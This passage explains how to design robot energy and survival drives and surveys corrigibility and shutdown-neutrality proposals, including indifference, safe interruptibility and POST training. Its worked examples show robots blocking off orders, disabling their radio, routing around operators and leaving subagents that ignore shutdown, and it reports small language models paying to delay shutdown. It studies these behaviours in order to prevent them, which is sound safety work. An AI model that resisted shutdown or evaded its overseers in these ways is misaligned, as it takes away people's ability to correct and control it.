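The calculation assumes that the errors average out, but a faulty gauge may always be wrong in the same direction. If a gauge always reads 20 points too low, the average of a thousand readings will also be 20 points too low, and the robot will overcharge its battery. To detect the error, the robot would need a second, independent way to measure the charge.

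### Setting a required chance of survival

A designer could instead require a certain probability of survival, and give no credit for exceeding it. In the random-walk model, where the robot gains a unit of energy with probability 0.55 and otherwise loses one, a 99 per cent chance of never running out requires the smallest store $B$ for which

$$\left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^B\le 0.01$$

The 24th unit of energy adds no reward, so even a tiny penalty for taking energy makes the robot stop at 23. Without that penalty, the robot has no reason either to take more or to stop, whereas a set point would penalise the excess.

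The result depends heavily on whether the robot knows its odds, as a small change in the probability of a gain shows.

| Required chance of never running out | Units needed if the chance of a gain is 0.55 | Units needed if it is 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 49 |
| 99% | 23 | 58 |
| 99.9% | 35 | 87 |
| 99.99% | 46 | 116 |

If a robot stores 23 units because it assumes 0.55, but the true figure is 0.52, it has a 16 per cent chance of running out. If the true figure is 0.50 or below, no store is large enough.

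A practical survival requirement therefore needs a time limit, which the designer has to choose carefully. A robot with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each day has only a 2.6 per cent chance of lasting a year, since $0.99^{365}\approx 0.026$. To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting the year, it would need a daily chance of about 99.997 per cent.

Even with a time limit, the robot may need more energy than its battery can hold. If it must then get as close to 99 per cent as it can, it will fill its battery and stay on the charger, which is what the designer wanted to prevent. It would be better for the robot to report that it can't meet the requirement and let its owners decide.

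The designer must also specify what counts as failing to survive. If shutdown counts, and the robot estimates a 2 per cent chance that its owners will switch it off, its chance of survival is below the required 99 per cent even with a full battery. This would give it a reason to make shutdown less likely, so the requirement should cover only running out of energy.

### Survival as a constraint

The roboticist Magnus Egerstedt, then at Georgia Tech, developed an approach he calls "robot ecology". He took the idea from animals, whose behaviour depends on what it takes to survive in their particular habitat. A robot designed this way treats its survival conditions as hard constraints and otherwise uses as little energy as it can.

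His colleague Gennaro Notomista turned this into control rules using control barrier functions. A control barrier function $h$ is positive when the robot is safely within its limits, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot that must get back to its charger, a simple version is

$$h(x,E)=E-E_{\min}-c\,d(x)$$

where $x$ is the robot's position, $E$ is the energy in its battery, $E_{\min}$ is a floor that it must not go below, $d(x)$ is the distance to the charger and $c$ is the energy it uses per metre. At each moment, the robot chooses its movement by solving

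$$\min_{u,\delta}\ \|u\|^2+\kappa\delta^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge-\alpha h,\qquad \dot h_{\text{task}}\ge-\alpha h_{\text{task}}-\delta$$

The command to the motors is $u$, and its squared size $\|u\|^2$ stands for the energy the robot spends. A dot means the rate of change over time. The function $h_{\text{task}}$ does for the task what $h$ does for survival. The robot may fall short on the task by an amount $\delta$, and $\kappa$ sets how heavily this shortfall counts. The positive number $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may approach a limit. Only the task constraint contains $\delta$, so the robot must still meet the survival constraint in full when it falls short on the task.

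Suppose the floor is 10 watt-hours and the robot is 400 metres from its charger, using 0.05 watt-hours per metre. It needs 20 watt-hours for the journey, so it must turn back when its battery is down to 30. At 50 watt-hours, $h$ is 20, so the robot is free to work and would gain nothing by having 60.

The rule also slows the robot before it reaches the limit. Each metre away from the charger uses 0.05 watt-hours and adds another 0.05 to the energy needed to return, so $h$ falls by 0.1. With $\alpha=0.1$ per second, the robot's top outward speed in metres per second equals $h$ in watt-hours. It can drive away at 1 metre per second when $h$ is 1, but not at all when $h$ is zero. On the way back, its battery level and the energy it still needs fall by the same amount, so it arrives with exactly 10 watt-hours.

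The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of $c$. If the return journey uses 0.08 watt-hours per metre, because of a headwind or a dragging wheel, the robot's 30 watt-hours will run out after 375 metres, 25 metres short of the charger. It should have turned back with 42 watt-hours left. The formula also requires the charger to be free when the robot arrives, which was often not the case in Kernbach's swarms.

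*Persistification of Robotic Tasks Using Control Barrier Functions* (Notomista, Ruf and Egerstedt, 2018) used energy constraints to let small mobile robots explore and monitor an area for longer than one charge allows. In 2020, Egerstedt's group installed SlothBot, a slow solar-powered robot, on a cable in the Atlanta Botanical Garden to monitor conditions there. They designed it to move only when necessary and to seek sunlight when it needed to recharge. SlothBot is an easier case than a warehouse patrol robot because a robot on a cable can't get lost. These trials tested whether robots could keep themselves charged, so they don't show how a robot with a survival constraint responds to an off command.

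### What the constraint should cover

A robot's response to being switched off depends on whether its constraint is to keep its battery above a minimum charge or to stay on. Switching it off at 45 watt-hours satisfies the battery constraint, because that charge is above the minimum and a robot that is off uses almost no energy.

Suppose the designer instead requires the robot to stay powered. Let $s(t)$ be 1 while the robot is on and 0 while it is off. The constraint is $s(t)=1$ at all times. Obeying an off command would make $s(t)=0$, which violates the constraint. This is worse than a survival bonus worth 10 points, because a robot with the bonus would comply if resisting lost it more than 10 points, while no loss of points would make the constrained robot comply.

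The designer can exempt shutdown by requiring

$$s(t)=1\quad\text{or}\quad o(t)=1$$

where $o(t)$ becomes 1 once an authorised person has given the off command. The constraint then no longer gives the robot a reason to resist, although an unfinished task still might. (Making the robot neutral about being switched off is a separate design problem.) Rule F2 in Google DeepMind's robot constitution, which ranks self-protection above obedience, has no such exemption. Adding one would take a single clause, though the language model would still have to follow it.

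### Doing only as much work as users need

The designer has to choose the size of an energy penalty, and a penalty that suits a smooth floor can make robots stop working on a thick carpet. The designer can avoid this by setting a required quality of work and having the robots use as little energy as they can while meeting it. If the carpet makes driving harder, the robots use more energy and keep patrolling.

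Matsumoto, Yoneda and Sugawara (2023), in *Autonomous Energy-Saving Behaviors with Fulfilling Requirements for Multi-Agent Cooperative Patrolling Problem*, tested this in simulation. Twenty agents patrolled a grid of 101 by 101 squares, where events such as dirt built up until an agent visited. The agents were required to keep the average number of waiting events at or below 600.

Each agent estimates how many events will be waiting if it rests, and learns from experience how much of the work the others will do. If it expects the team to meet the requirement, it may return to its charger early or stay there longer. The probability that it chooses to save energy is

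$$P=1-\frac{U_s+U_f}{U_l}$$

where $U_s$ is the number of events it has cleared per step recently, $U_f$ is the number it expects to clear per step in the near future, and $U_l$ is its average over a longer past period. If the fraction is above 1, the agent counts it as 1 and doesn't rest. An agent whose recent and expected work add up to a quarter of its longer-term average therefore rests with a probability of 75 per cent.

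In 50 trials, the agents used about 30.9 per cent less energy than with a method without energy saving, and 24.0 per cent less than with an earlier energy-saving method. The backlog of events was 40.3 and 26.2 per cent larger, respectively, but stayed within the requirement. In a second environment with fewer events, the agents used almost half as much energy as with the earlier energy-saving method.

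The agents also split into two groups without being told to. Some patrolled almost constantly, while others spent more than 800,000 of the last million steps resting. Matsumoto and colleagues then had the system switch off the agents that seemed least necessary, one at a time. It switched off six to eight of the 20, usually seven, and the rest still met the requirement. This reduced energy use only slightly further, because those agents had mostly been resting, but it freed them for use elsewhere. The agents got no reward for staying on and had no way to prevent the shutdown, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents would resist being switched off.

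The method assumes that the agents have the correct event rate for each place. If events were twice as common as those rates implied, the agents could estimate a backlog of 600 when the true figure was 1,200, and keep resting. The requirement also applies only to the total backlog, so a team could meet it while neglecting one place. A warehouse owner might want a separate limit for the back door.

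### Quotas at the charger

When robots share a charger, limiting what each one seeks may not prevent conflict. The dock in the two-robot example can deliver 40 units. If each robot requires a 98 per cent chance of never running out, each needs 20 units and there is enough for both. If each requires a 99 per cent chance, they need 46 units between them and compete for the last few.

A quota of 20 units per robot prevents either robot from taking more than half. The dock can enforce the quota by cutting off the current, so it works whatever the robots' rewards are. But an equal quota is inefficient when the robots have different needs, for example when robot A's site has a gain probability of 0.55 and B's has 0.52.

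| Units for A | Units for B | A's chance of never running out | B's chance of never running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 98.2% | 79.8% |
| 15 | 25 | 95.1% | 86.5% |

Moving five units to B lowers A's chance by about three percentage points and raises B's by almost seven. To set such quotas, the dock needs an estimate of each robot's needs. If it relies on the robots' own reports, a robot that gains from extra charge also gains from exaggerating its needs. This is a reasonable worry because concealment evolved in Mitri's robots.

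An energy quota also doesn't limit how long a robot occupies the dock, so it wouldn't by itself prevent the crowding that Kernbach saw.

Another option is to reward a robot for letting others charge, but a similar reward did not reliably teach learning programs to take turns in Pihlakas's sharing test. Two agents had one food source that only one could use at a time, and each earned a cooperation score when the other ate. With changing layouts, the learning programs scored between about −82 and −90, close to the −87 for random moves and far below the 41.5 for handwritten rules. GPT-4o mini scored 11.35, but in only one trial. When the layout stayed the same, the best learning program reached −3.64.

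### Making another's need count as one's own

A more ambitious proposal would make a robot's own condition depend on that of others. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) argue that an artificial agent needs something like empathy to avoid harming people, and that recognising their emotions is not enough. They propose giving the agent a vulnerable body, as Man and Damasio had suggested, and having it learn to treat harm to others as a threat to itself.

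A simple way to write this is to have robot A minimise

$$d_A^2+w\,d_B^2$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two robots' distances from their battery set points, in steps of ten percentage points, and $w$ is the weight A gives to B. Suppose A is at its set point and B is 40 points below. If A gives B 10 points of charge, A's total changes from $16w$ to $1+9w$, so it gains whenever $w$ is above 1/7. With $w=1$, it gives 20 points, which leaves both robots 20 below their targets.

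In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man simulated agents that earned reward for reducing the deviations of their internal states from set points. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own state, and therefore its reward. Across three simple environments, the agents learned to help only when the partner's state affected their own.

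This is good evidence that coupling can produce helping, but the designers built the coupling in and the agents could not remove it. A more capable robot might find it easier to stop monitoring its partner than to help, because either would end its own deficit. Coupling also requires the robot to have a reliable measure of its partner's state. A robot can transmit its battery level, but people have no such gauge, and a robot that misjudges what someone needs may interfere with them while trying to help.

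Coupling could also spread a failure from one robot to another. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, a vulnerable agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. If robot A's condition falls with robot B's, A may become less able to help just when B needs it most.

The effect on shutdown depends on how the designer scores a partner that is switched off. If A treats B's shutdown as a large deviation from B's set point, A has an incentive to stop the owner from switching B off, even if A would not resist its own shutdown. To prevent this, the designer would have to exempt authorised shutdowns of B as well as of A.

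## Designs that make a robot neutral about being switched off

A robot whose survival constraint exempts authorised shutdowns can still have a reason to resist them, such as an unfinished task. Other designs aim to make the robot neutral, so that it neither prevents its shutdown nor seeks it, whatever else it values.

Suppose an operator orders a warehouse robot off while it is heading for its charger with little battery left. It has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the charger. If it gets there, it will earn another 10 points from its patrols and a survival bonus. If its battery runs out on the way, it earns nothing more. Carrying on is therefore worth 9 points on average, and being off is worth zero. The robot loses 2 points if it blocks the order, so unless it is designed to be neutral about being switched off, it blocks the order for an expected gain of 7 points.

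A robot that obeyed this one order could still be hard to control. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, sets out four broader requirements, which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. First, the machine should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. Second, it should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Third, it should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons. Fourth, it should preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Most of the designs below meet the first requirement much better than the third.

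### Obedience above self-protection

Asimov's laws put protecting people first, obeying orders second and, in the Third Law, the robot's own existence last. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) dates the three laws to the 1942 story *Runaround*. Under them, the low-battery robot switches off unless this would endanger somebody, however many points it loses. (The AutoRT rules, which put self-protection above obedience, could give the opposite result.)

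The plot of *Runaround* depends on a robot that doesn't rank its laws strictly. An engineer casually orders it towards something dangerous, but its makers have given it an unusually strong Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. It ends up circling the danger at the distance where the order and the Third Law balance.

A weighted sum can fail in a similar way. If the designer gives the warehouse robot 7.5 points for obeying, it obeys while its battery is low, because blocking the order is worth only 7. Once it has charged, carrying on is worth the full 10 points and blocking the order is worth 8, so it disobeys. An operator who had tested the off command only when the battery was nearly empty would not expect this.

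Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol built physical robots that put a person's safety above their own. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes their "consequence engine", a simulation inside the robot that predicts how each possible action would affect the robot and people nearby. If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot can protect itself. Otherwise it must choose the action least unsafe for the person.

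In the tests, other robots played people who were walking towards a hole. The robot diverted a single "human" every time and never fell in itself. When there were two to rescue, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that Vanderelst and Winfield later put Asimov's three laws into a humanoid robot. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, notes that the Bristol work addressed each law in an experiment.

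*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes scoring that used a weighted sum instead of a strict ranking. The engines combined how close people were to danger with how close the robot was to danger and to its goal, so a large gain for the robot could in principle outweigh a small danger to a person. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a version that orders tasks by each law. The researchers tested it with a model checker, which searches through the possible cases instead of sampling a few.

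Strict ranking needs a rule for ties. A robot that measures people's distance from danger will almost never find two routes exactly equal, so it could settle every choice on a few millimetres and never consider its battery. The designer can treat differences of less than 10 centimetres as ties, but then the ranking may contradict itself, because route A can tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C. An off order is easier to rank because the robot either obeys it or doesn't.

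Ranking obedience first also has no effect until an order arrives. A robot that obeys every order it receives may still drive out of radio range.

### Five ranked terms

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to cover that gap by ranking several safety terms above the task:

1. Deference gives 1 point for proposing an action and waiting for the human's answer. Acting without waiting, or switching itself off unasked, loses the robot 1 point.
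2. Switch access penalises any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness gives 1 point if everything the robot tells the human is true, and takes 1 away otherwise.
4. Caution penalises actions that change how well the robot could pursue a range of other goals, as irreversible actions do.
5. The task reward comes last and can't exceed a limit $B$ in either direction.

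The robot maximises $\alpha_1U_1+\dots+\alpha_5U_5$, where $U_1$ to $U_5$ are the terms and the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ get smaller down the list. A sum behaves like a ranking only if the gaps between the weights are large enough. If $c$ is the size of the caution penalty for an irreversible action, the conditions are

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

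Suppose the warehouse robot's patrols and survival bonus go into the fifth term, with $B=10$ and $c=0.5$. If $\alpha_5$ is 1, then $\alpha_4$ must be above 40, and weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. The robot proposes to drive to the charger, the operator gives the off command, and the robot switches off. The bonus can stay only because it has a limit, since no weights are large enough for a reward that can grow without limit. If the designer lengthens the robot's planning horizon and this raises the total to 100 points, $\alpha_4$ must be above 400.

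These weights satisfy the conditions only narrowly, and Nayebi shows why that matters when a robot has to learn the terms from data. If the robot plans perfectly but its estimate of the total is off by up to 0.01 points, the proven upper limit on the chance of a failure is about 12 per cent, though the true chance may be much lower.

All this concerns a single decision. Nayebi also gives a theorem for many decisions in a row, but its conditions are much stricter than they look. The safety margin for the caution term, which is always less than $\alpha_4$, must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest possible reward per step. That reward includes the top four weights, none of which is smaller than $\alpha_4$, so the theorem requires at least

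$$\alpha_4>\frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha_4,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma<\frac19$$

At a discount factor of 1/9, a point earned ten steps ahead is worth less than a billionth of a point now, so a robot would see almost no value in a 20-step drive to its charger. The theorem as stated doesn't cover higher discount factors, though a better proof might, and the design may well work at them.

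The deference term is also awkward for a robot that works alone. If nobody is there at night to approve the drive, the robot must either lose points by going or wait until its battery is flat. Nayebi lists robotic control among the open problems, because the caution term doesn't yet cover continuous movements.

### Self-preservation from an information measure

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed a way to get the effect of Asimov's laws without a robot that understands words such as "harm" and "obey". Their 2017 paper, *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, uses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses:

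$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's next few actions from state $s$, $S'$ is what its sensors register afterwards, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, in bits. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ for the actions. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. A robot that can reach 16 distinguishable positions has 4 bits of empowerment. With a flat battery it can reach only one position, so its empowerment is zero.

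A robot that maximises its own empowerment therefore recharges, although nobody has given it a reward for charge. Salge and Polani use the human's empowerment in the same way to stand for protection, since an injured or trapped person can do less. For obedience they measure how much the human's actions influence the robot. The designer has to combine the three, for example as

$$w_R\,\mathcal{E}_R+w_H\,\mathcal{E}_H+w_T\,\mathcal{E}_{H\to R}$$

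where $R$ stands for the robot, $H$ for the human and $H\to R$ for the human's influence on the robot.

In the example, suppose switching off reduces the robot's empowerment by 4 bits. A robot that ignores off orders takes away the operator's choice between on and off, which is worth 1 bit. If nothing else changes, the robot obeys only if $w_T$ is more than four times $w_R$. Empowerment measures influence and doesn't determine these weights.

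The balance also depends on details that seem to have little to do with obedience. If sharper sensors let the robot distinguish 256 positions instead of 16, its own empowerment would be 8 bits, and it would start to ignore the off order unless the designer raised $w_T$ to more than eight times $w_R$. Letting it plan more steps ahead could have the same effect. Turner's measure of power is also higher when an agent has many options, so a robot with a large $w_R$ has a direct reason for the behaviour that his theorems describe. Salge and Polani demonstrated their proposal in simple simulated scenarios.

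### Making off worth as much as on

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues examined it in their 2015 paper. The designer adds a correction to the robot's reward for being switched off, equal to the difference between what staying on and being off would otherwise be worth:

$$C=V_{\text{on}}-V_{\text{off}}=9-0=9$$

The low-battery robot now expects 9 points whether it carries on or switches off. If it blocks the order, it loses 2 points and gets only 7, so it complies. The correction is only a number in the robot's calculation. If a larger survival bonus makes carrying on worth 90 points, the correction rises to 90 as well. Indifference can therefore work with a survival bonus of any finite size.

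The correction has to be updated whenever the robot learns something that changes the value of carrying on. Suppose the correction stays at 9 after the robot learns that another machine is blocking the charger, which reduces that value to 2. The robot would then gain 7 points by getting somebody to switch it off.

The robot's neutrality also depends on which alternative the designer uses to calculate the correction. Suppose the aisle past the operator's office is slow, and a robot driving through it has only an 85 per cent chance of reaching the charger. If the program calculates the correction once the robot is in that aisle, being off is worth 8.5 points. A clear aisle with no operator is still worth 9, so the robot goes that way and never gets the order. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) identifies this incentive to avoid the order and suggests basing the correction on what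 the robot would expect to score if it avoided shutdown, which here is 9.

Even a correctly set compensating reward gives the robot no motive to keep the switch working. If the radio that receives the off command breaks, the robot gains nothing by spending energy to repair it. When the battery is low, the robot may even gain by turning the radio off. Suppose that doing so saves enough electricity to raise its chance of reaching the charger from 90 to 92 per cent. Turning the radio off is then worth 9.2 points, while leaving it on is worth 9 whether or not an off command comes. The robot therefore turns the radio off, and the operator can no longer contact it.

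An indifferent robot also plans as though nobody will switch it off, because a shutdown never changes its total. It might cross a fire exit just when a shutdown order is likely, and then stop there. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt show that the same failure to prepare can lead an indifferent agent to build subagents (separate programs that act on its behalf) that don't obey shutdown orders. The warehouse robot might leave a program on the dock's computer that keeps sending other robots on its patrol after the robot itself is off. Their proof that indifference leads to proper shutdown behaviour assumes that the human stays vigilant and can still shut down the agent and all its subagents.

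Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a safety layer designed to address part of this problem. The layer gives agents an incentive to protect its key elements while still allowing authorised people to change the agents' goals. Holtman supports the design with a simulator and with proofs that cover a large set of "non-hostile universes". He leaves open how an agent should behave after a successful attack on its safety features.

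### Interruptions that teach the robot nothing

Indifference changes how a robot values an order to switch off that it foresees. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked instead whether a robot that operators often stop during training will learn to avoid being stopped. The answer depends on which part of the robot's experience the learning rule uses.

Suppose the robot can reach its charger by driving past the operator's office or by taking a longer route. The office route is worth 9 points if nobody stops the robot, and the longer route is worth 8. The operator stops the robot at the office half the time, and when that happens it gets zero points.

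Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, both move this value towards a target. If $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the new situation and $a'$ the next action, the targets are

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Sarsa uses the next action that the robot actually takes, including a stop that the operator imposes. Its value for the office route is therefore the average of 9 and 0, or 4.5 if we ignore discounting. The robot learns to take the longer route, as it would whenever the operator stopped it more than one time in nine.

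Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, whatever the robot then does. At the office the best action is to drive on, so the route keeps its value of 9. The robot continues to drive past the office, and the operator still stops it half of the time. If the robot could also disable the operator's control at a loss of 2 points, Q-learning would give it no reason to do so.

The result depends on how the program records the interruption. If it records that the operator replaced "drive on" with "stop", the interruption changes only the value it learns for stopping. But if the operator cuts the power, the program may record that the robot drove on and then earned nothing more. Q-learning would then learn, as Sarsa does, that driving past the office leads to no further reward. An engineer who wants the robot to ignore such shutdowns has to relabel or remove that last step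 before training.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility, under which a robot must learn, despite interruptions, a policy that would eventually be optimal if they stopped. The chance that an interruption takes effect must stay below 1 during training, so that the robot can't be stopped all the time, but must approach 1 in the long run. Q-learning meets the definition if the robot explores enough.

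Both assumptions are easier to satisfy in a simulator than in a warehouse, where owners can't accept an off command that works only some of the time, and a robot that keeps trying every action will sometimes run its battery flat. Policy-gradient methods, which engineers often use to train walking robots, are not safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that a simple modification can sometimes fix this for methods of this kind.

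Safe interruptibility covers only what a robot learns from being stopped. A robot with a map, a model of the off switch and a planner could work out that a longer route avoids the operator, even if nobody had ever stopped it.

### No preference between long and short lives

Indifference depends on an exact balance. If the correction is 8.9 when it should be 9, the robot slightly prefers to stay on, and at 9.1 it slightly prefers to be off. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a lack of preference that small changes don't upset. The robot may prefer one life to another of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however much better one of them is. (POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent.)

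Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. This need not mean that the robot will resist shutdown at random, because real choices rarely fix how long a robot runs and instead make an early shutdown more or less likely. The table applies Thornley's reasoning to the low-battery robot, for a case in which neither complying with shutdown nor blocking it is certain to work.

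| | Chance of going off now | Points if it goes off now | Chance of going off later | Points if it goes off later | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 90% | 0 | 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| Block the order | 10% | −2 | 90% | 7 | 6.1 |

A robot that maximises expected points blocks the shutdown order. A neutral robot compares complying and blocking separately for each possible shutdown time. If it goes off now, complying gives 0 points and blocking gives −2. If it goes off later, complying gives 9 and blocking gives 7. Complying is better in both cases, so the neutral robot complies.

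A neutral agent never sacrifices anything to make one length of life more likely than another. Thornley derives this general principle from the agent's lack of preference between different lengths of life and a further assumption, which he illustrates with a prize wheel of ice cream flavours. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

The designer has to decide what counts as the end of the robot's life. If a flat battery counts, a robot that is neutral about how long it lives has no reason to spend energy reaching the charger just to live longer. If only an authorised shutdown counts, a robot with a flat battery is still alive but gets nothing done. However long its life lasts, it can do more work with a charged battery, so it recharges and still accepts an order to switch off.

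A survival bonus makes a robot prefer longer lives to shorter ones. With $b=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bonuses from 100 steps are worth 6.3 points and those from 50 steps 3.9, so the robot prefers the longer life even if it does the same work in both. Between two lives of the same length, the bonus doesn't affect the robot's choice, because it adds the same amount to each. A designer who combines the bonus with a neutral design, changing neither, therefore gets either a robot that isn't neutral or a bonus that has no effect. The designer can keep a battery set point, because two lives of the same length can differ in how well the robot keeps its charge.

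The argument fails when resisting shutdown doesn't set back the agent's other goals. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory on top of its off button because the site is convenient. The low-battery robot that turns off its radio is similar. Doing so lets it get more done however long it runs, so neutrality doesn't stop it. Thornley recommends several separate ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. A wired emergency stop could be one of them. He expects subagents to be less of a problem if the agent makes them by copying itself, because the copies would also be neutral.

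### Training for neutrality

Thornley and his colleagues train this lack of preference with a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent goes through the same small grid many times and collects coins. It can reach a button that delays its shutdown and so gives it time to reach a more valuable coin. As Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe it, the reward for a coin of value $c$ in run $i$ is

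$$r(c)=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where $a$ is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose its present length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of that length. The constant $\lambda$ is below 1, and they set it to 0.9.

Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long life in all of its first four runs. In the fifth, the factor in front is $0.9^{2}=0.81$ for another long life and $0.9^{-2}\approx1.23$ for a short one. An agent that remembered its earlier choices could raise its score by switching to the length it had chosen less often. This agent can't remember them, so its best option is to choose each length with equal probability. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage a long life has from offering more to collect.

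*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with simple agents in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent chose between the lengths, with a maximum of 1, and the networks scored about 0.75. They measured usefulness by the share of coins an agent collected out of those available in the length it chose. The networks scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness, depending on the learning algorithm, than networks with an ordinary reward.

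In a later account of the project, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, researchers applied the method to two small language models. They trained the models on 2,048 written choices between lives of fixed length, then tested them on 500 choices of a new kind, in which the models could give up points to make a later shutdown more likely.

| Model | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown, before training | After training | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before training | After training |
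|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The models applied what they had learned to a kind of choice they hadn't seen in training, which is the most encouraging result so far. How safe this training would make a robot depends on how the robot picks its actions. If it always takes the most likely option, it would almost never give something up to delay shutdown. If it samples from the probabilities, as language models often do, a robot running Qwen would still do so about three times in ten. Llama also overgeneralized and tended to avoid affecting its shutdown time even when doing so improved its score for every length of life.

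Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less competent. In his example, an agent's life lasts two steps, but it can press a button to add three more, in which it could collect another coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral one does so only half the time, even if the extra steps would bring in a thousand coins. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares each life only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised this total would have to prefer the longer life.

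Owners lose little from this training if they set the robot's hours themselves. But if they want the robot to notice when another hour would finish the job and keep itself running, they need the preference that the training removes. Thorstad doubts that resistance to shutdown is a serious enough problem to justify this loss. He argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would take an urgent shutdown request as a sign that continuing could do harm, much like the robot in the off-switch game. A robot with a survival bonus would still have a reason to stay on after such a request.

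### The designs side by side

| Design | What it requires | Can a survival criterion stay? | Tried on a physical robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking obedience above self-protection | A limit on lower-ranked rewards, a rule for ties, and separate protection for the off switch | Yes, at a lower rank and with a limit on its total | Yes, to keep people out of danger, but no known test with an off order |
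| Empowerment | A model of what the robot and the people near it can do, and weights that suit its sensors | Yes, the measure already includes one, but its weight must be small | No, simulated demonstrations only |
| Indifference | An accurate and up-to-date estimate of what staying on is worth, and another way to keep the switch working | Yes, because the correction grows with it | No known test; Holtman's related design ran in simulation |
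| Interruptibility | Q-learning or a similar method, enough exploration, and records that treat a stop as the operator's action | Yes, if the robot learns by trial and error and doesn't plan around the switch | No known test |
| No preference between lengths of life | Training in random choice, some loss from every way of resisting, and a definition of shutdown that excludes flat batteries | A survival bonus can't, but a battery set point can | No, only simulated grids and written choices |
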